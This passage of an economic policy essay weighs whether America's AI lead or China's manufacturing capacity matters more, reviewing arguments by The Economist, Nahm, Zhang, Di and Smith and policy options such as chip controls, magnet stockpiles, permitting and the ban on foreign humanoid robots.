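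### Whether brains can beat brawn

The Economist argues that America can count on "brains beating brawn" only if it makes a discrete leap to self-improving superintelligence. Without one, it expects Chinese models to stay close enough to American ones that the number of robots and drones will matter more than small differences in intelligence.

We can test this with the manufacturing shares and the model gap. Suppose each country's robots can do most physical work as soon as its AI reaches a certain level, and Chinese AI reaches that level seven months after American AI. If a robot-run industrial base doubles every year, America's 15 units grow to about 22 in those seven months, well short of China's 33. America would need a lead of about 14 months to match China, or 27 months if doubling took two years.

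Fourteen months is also the widest gap that Epoch AI recorded between 2023 and 2025. A lead of that size would not require a dramatic leap in AI, but manufacturing value added probably overstates America's starting position. If we start instead from the number of industrial robots each country installed in 2025, America would need a lead of more than three years at yearly doubling.

The Economist is therefore probably right that today's lead is too small. But even a leap in software would not produce an economic lead unless it quickly led to capable robots and factories to build them. The main exception is a cyberattack or another operation that needs little production.

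### Nahm and Zhang on China's factories

The political scientist Jonas Nahm argues that America invents AI while China puts it to work. His February 2026 New York Times article, republished by DT Next as *AI factories*, reports that China has built more than 30,000 smart factories, where AI guides machines, schedules work and finds defects. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes far more cars per worker than its California one, though the factories' different models and suppliers could explain some of the difference.

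Nahm also cites a survey of American manufacturers. Only 18 per cent had a formal AI strategy for their operations, three quarters struggled to connect older machines to digital systems, and eight in ten were short of workers who could use AI tools. He thinks these practical problems matter more than a lack of technology.

Nahm's argument is strongest if AI improves gradually. Superintelligence could write the software that connects an old machine to a new system and teach workers to use it, but it couldn't install missing sensors or pay for new equipment. More than half of the manufacturers said the upfront cost was prohibitive. China's lead in using AI might therefore shrink quickly, while its lead in modern machinery would last longer. Nahm's argument doesn't depend much on how far Chinese models trail, because a model seven months behind the best can still schedule a production line.

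Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that China's excess factory capacity helps it collect data for training AI. Local officials have long earned promotion by meeting investment targets, so the country builds more factories than it can use profitably. The resulting price wars hurt profits but spread cheap hardware widely, and that hardware collects the data. More than 60 per cent of electric cars sold in China have driver-assistance features, and DJI says its drones spray about a third of the country's farmland.

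Zhang assumes that data from the physical world will remain scarce and that Chinese firms can learn from it faster than American firms can improve their models. The first assumption is reasonable for robots, since recordings of physical work are expensive to collect. But some data is much more useful than other data. An AI learns little about wiring a house from a robot arm that repeats one weld a million times. A future AI might also need far fewer examples than current ones do.

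Overcapacity also lets China raise output quickly, an advantage Zhang doesn't discuss. A factory that runs at 70 per cent of capacity can raise output by 43 per cent without a new building. In a war or a rush to build robots, China could use its idle capacity while its rivals were still waiting for permits. This advantage would be greatest in the first few years, when construction delays matter most.

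### Di's strategy and Smith's doubts

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who has frequent contact with Chinese officials, describes in *China's AI Strategy* how China could win without building superintelligence first. He wrote in September 2025 that Americans were betting on a singularity that might never come, while Chinese firms earned money by improving mines, ports and hospitals. He expected electricity shortages to hold back American AI. He argued that China should use subsidies and diplomacy to spread its AI to other countries, at a loss if necessary, because the data and income of the six billion people outside China and the United States would decide the contest.

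Di's doubts about superintelligence are harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. His prediction about electricity may still come true, but so far America has found enough power to run most of the world's AI chips. China trails in AI income, with its six leading AI firms earning about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

Even so, the plan could work if physical work stays scarce. Cheap Chinese models would force American firms to cut their prices, and most of the gain from AI would then go to countries with factories and workers, as it did in the two-country illustration when several firms competed to sell AI. Chinese models would only need to be good enough for ordinary business use. The plan would fail if America reached superintelligence and Chinese models became useless by comparison, even if they were cheap.

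The economics blogger Noah Smith has become more pessimistic about China. In November 2026 he argued on Noahpinion that AI is ending the era of technology and production that China built its system for, and that modern China adapts badly when everything changes. He also thinks its manufacturing drive has reached its limits. The government spends about 4 per cent of GDP a year on subsidies for manufacturers, but profits in cars, steel and solar panels are collapsing because neither Chinese nor foreign customers can absorb the output.

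Smith says China's share of world manufacturing, measured in dollars, peaked during the pandemic and has gradually fallen since. The Economist says the share has risen over the past decade and will probably keep rising. Both can be right about the past because they cover different periods. Falling Chinese prices would also reduce China's share in dollars even if its factories made more goods, so Smith's evidence is better for judging China's profits than its capacity to make drones.

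Smith's main claim depends on physical production soon losing its importance. If people still do most physical work for another decade, China's factories and workers will remain valuable during that time, however badly its institutions adapt. Even capable robots would not make factories obsolete immediately, because a country needs factories to build the robots. Smith himself says that mastery of manufacturing might bring automatic victory in a long war. His argument is more convincing about China's chances of becoming the dominant world power than about the next ten years of industrial competition.

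### Policies for a long limit and a short one

If physical work will need people for ten years or more, America has the most to gain from expanding its own and its allies' physical capacity. The Economist recommends joint trade and industrial policies to secure a friendly supply chain for robots. Tariffs on allies undermine this because they make Japanese and German machinery more expensive for American factories. Nahm makes the same objection to tariffs on imported robots and sensors.

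Governments could start with the bottlenecks that are cheapest to fix. A large stockpile of magnets would cost little compared with the production it protects, and would give mines and separation plants outside China time to open. Guaranteed orders for motors and actuators would help suppliers expand before robots are good enough to create demand for these parts.

Training electricians takes longer to help. But even if capable robots went into production in 2028, making enough of them would probably take most of a decade, so an electrician who began an apprenticeship in 2027 would still have several years of useful work after qualifying. Training more electricians would be a waste only if robots became capable and plentiful much faster than that.

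Faster permits would help too, but voters may not agree to them. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, reports that 40 local ballot measures in ten states proposed tighter restrictions on building data centres in the November 2026 elections, and that 30 of them won more than 70 per cent of the vote. A government that wants more factories and power lines might do better to approve those before data centres, since they face less of this opposition and would be useful whatever happens to AI.

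Chip controls would do little for America's economic lead if the limit lasts a long time. In the calculation with σ = 0.5, a sevenfold advantage in computing power raised output by only about 3 per cent. The controls could still be worthwhile for keeping the best AI out of China's cyber and weapons programmes, but governments should weigh that benefit against the risk that China responds by cutting off supplies of magnets or robot parts.

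If the limit lasted only a short time, chip controls would be much more valuable, because each month's lead in capable robots would add industrial capacity. America would also have more reason to protect its models from theft and to fund research on robot hands. New training programmes for electricians would matter less. Power stations, transformer factories and sources of magnets would still be good investments, since a robot-run economy would need all of them.

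America's ban on new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs would also do more economic harm. The Federal Communications Commission announced the ban in July 2026 because of security risks, and PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that it also covers new power inverters. The ban does little economic harm while most humanoids go to laboratories. But if Chinese firms make 97 per cent of humanoids, manufacturers elsewhere would have to double their combined output five times to match China's current output.
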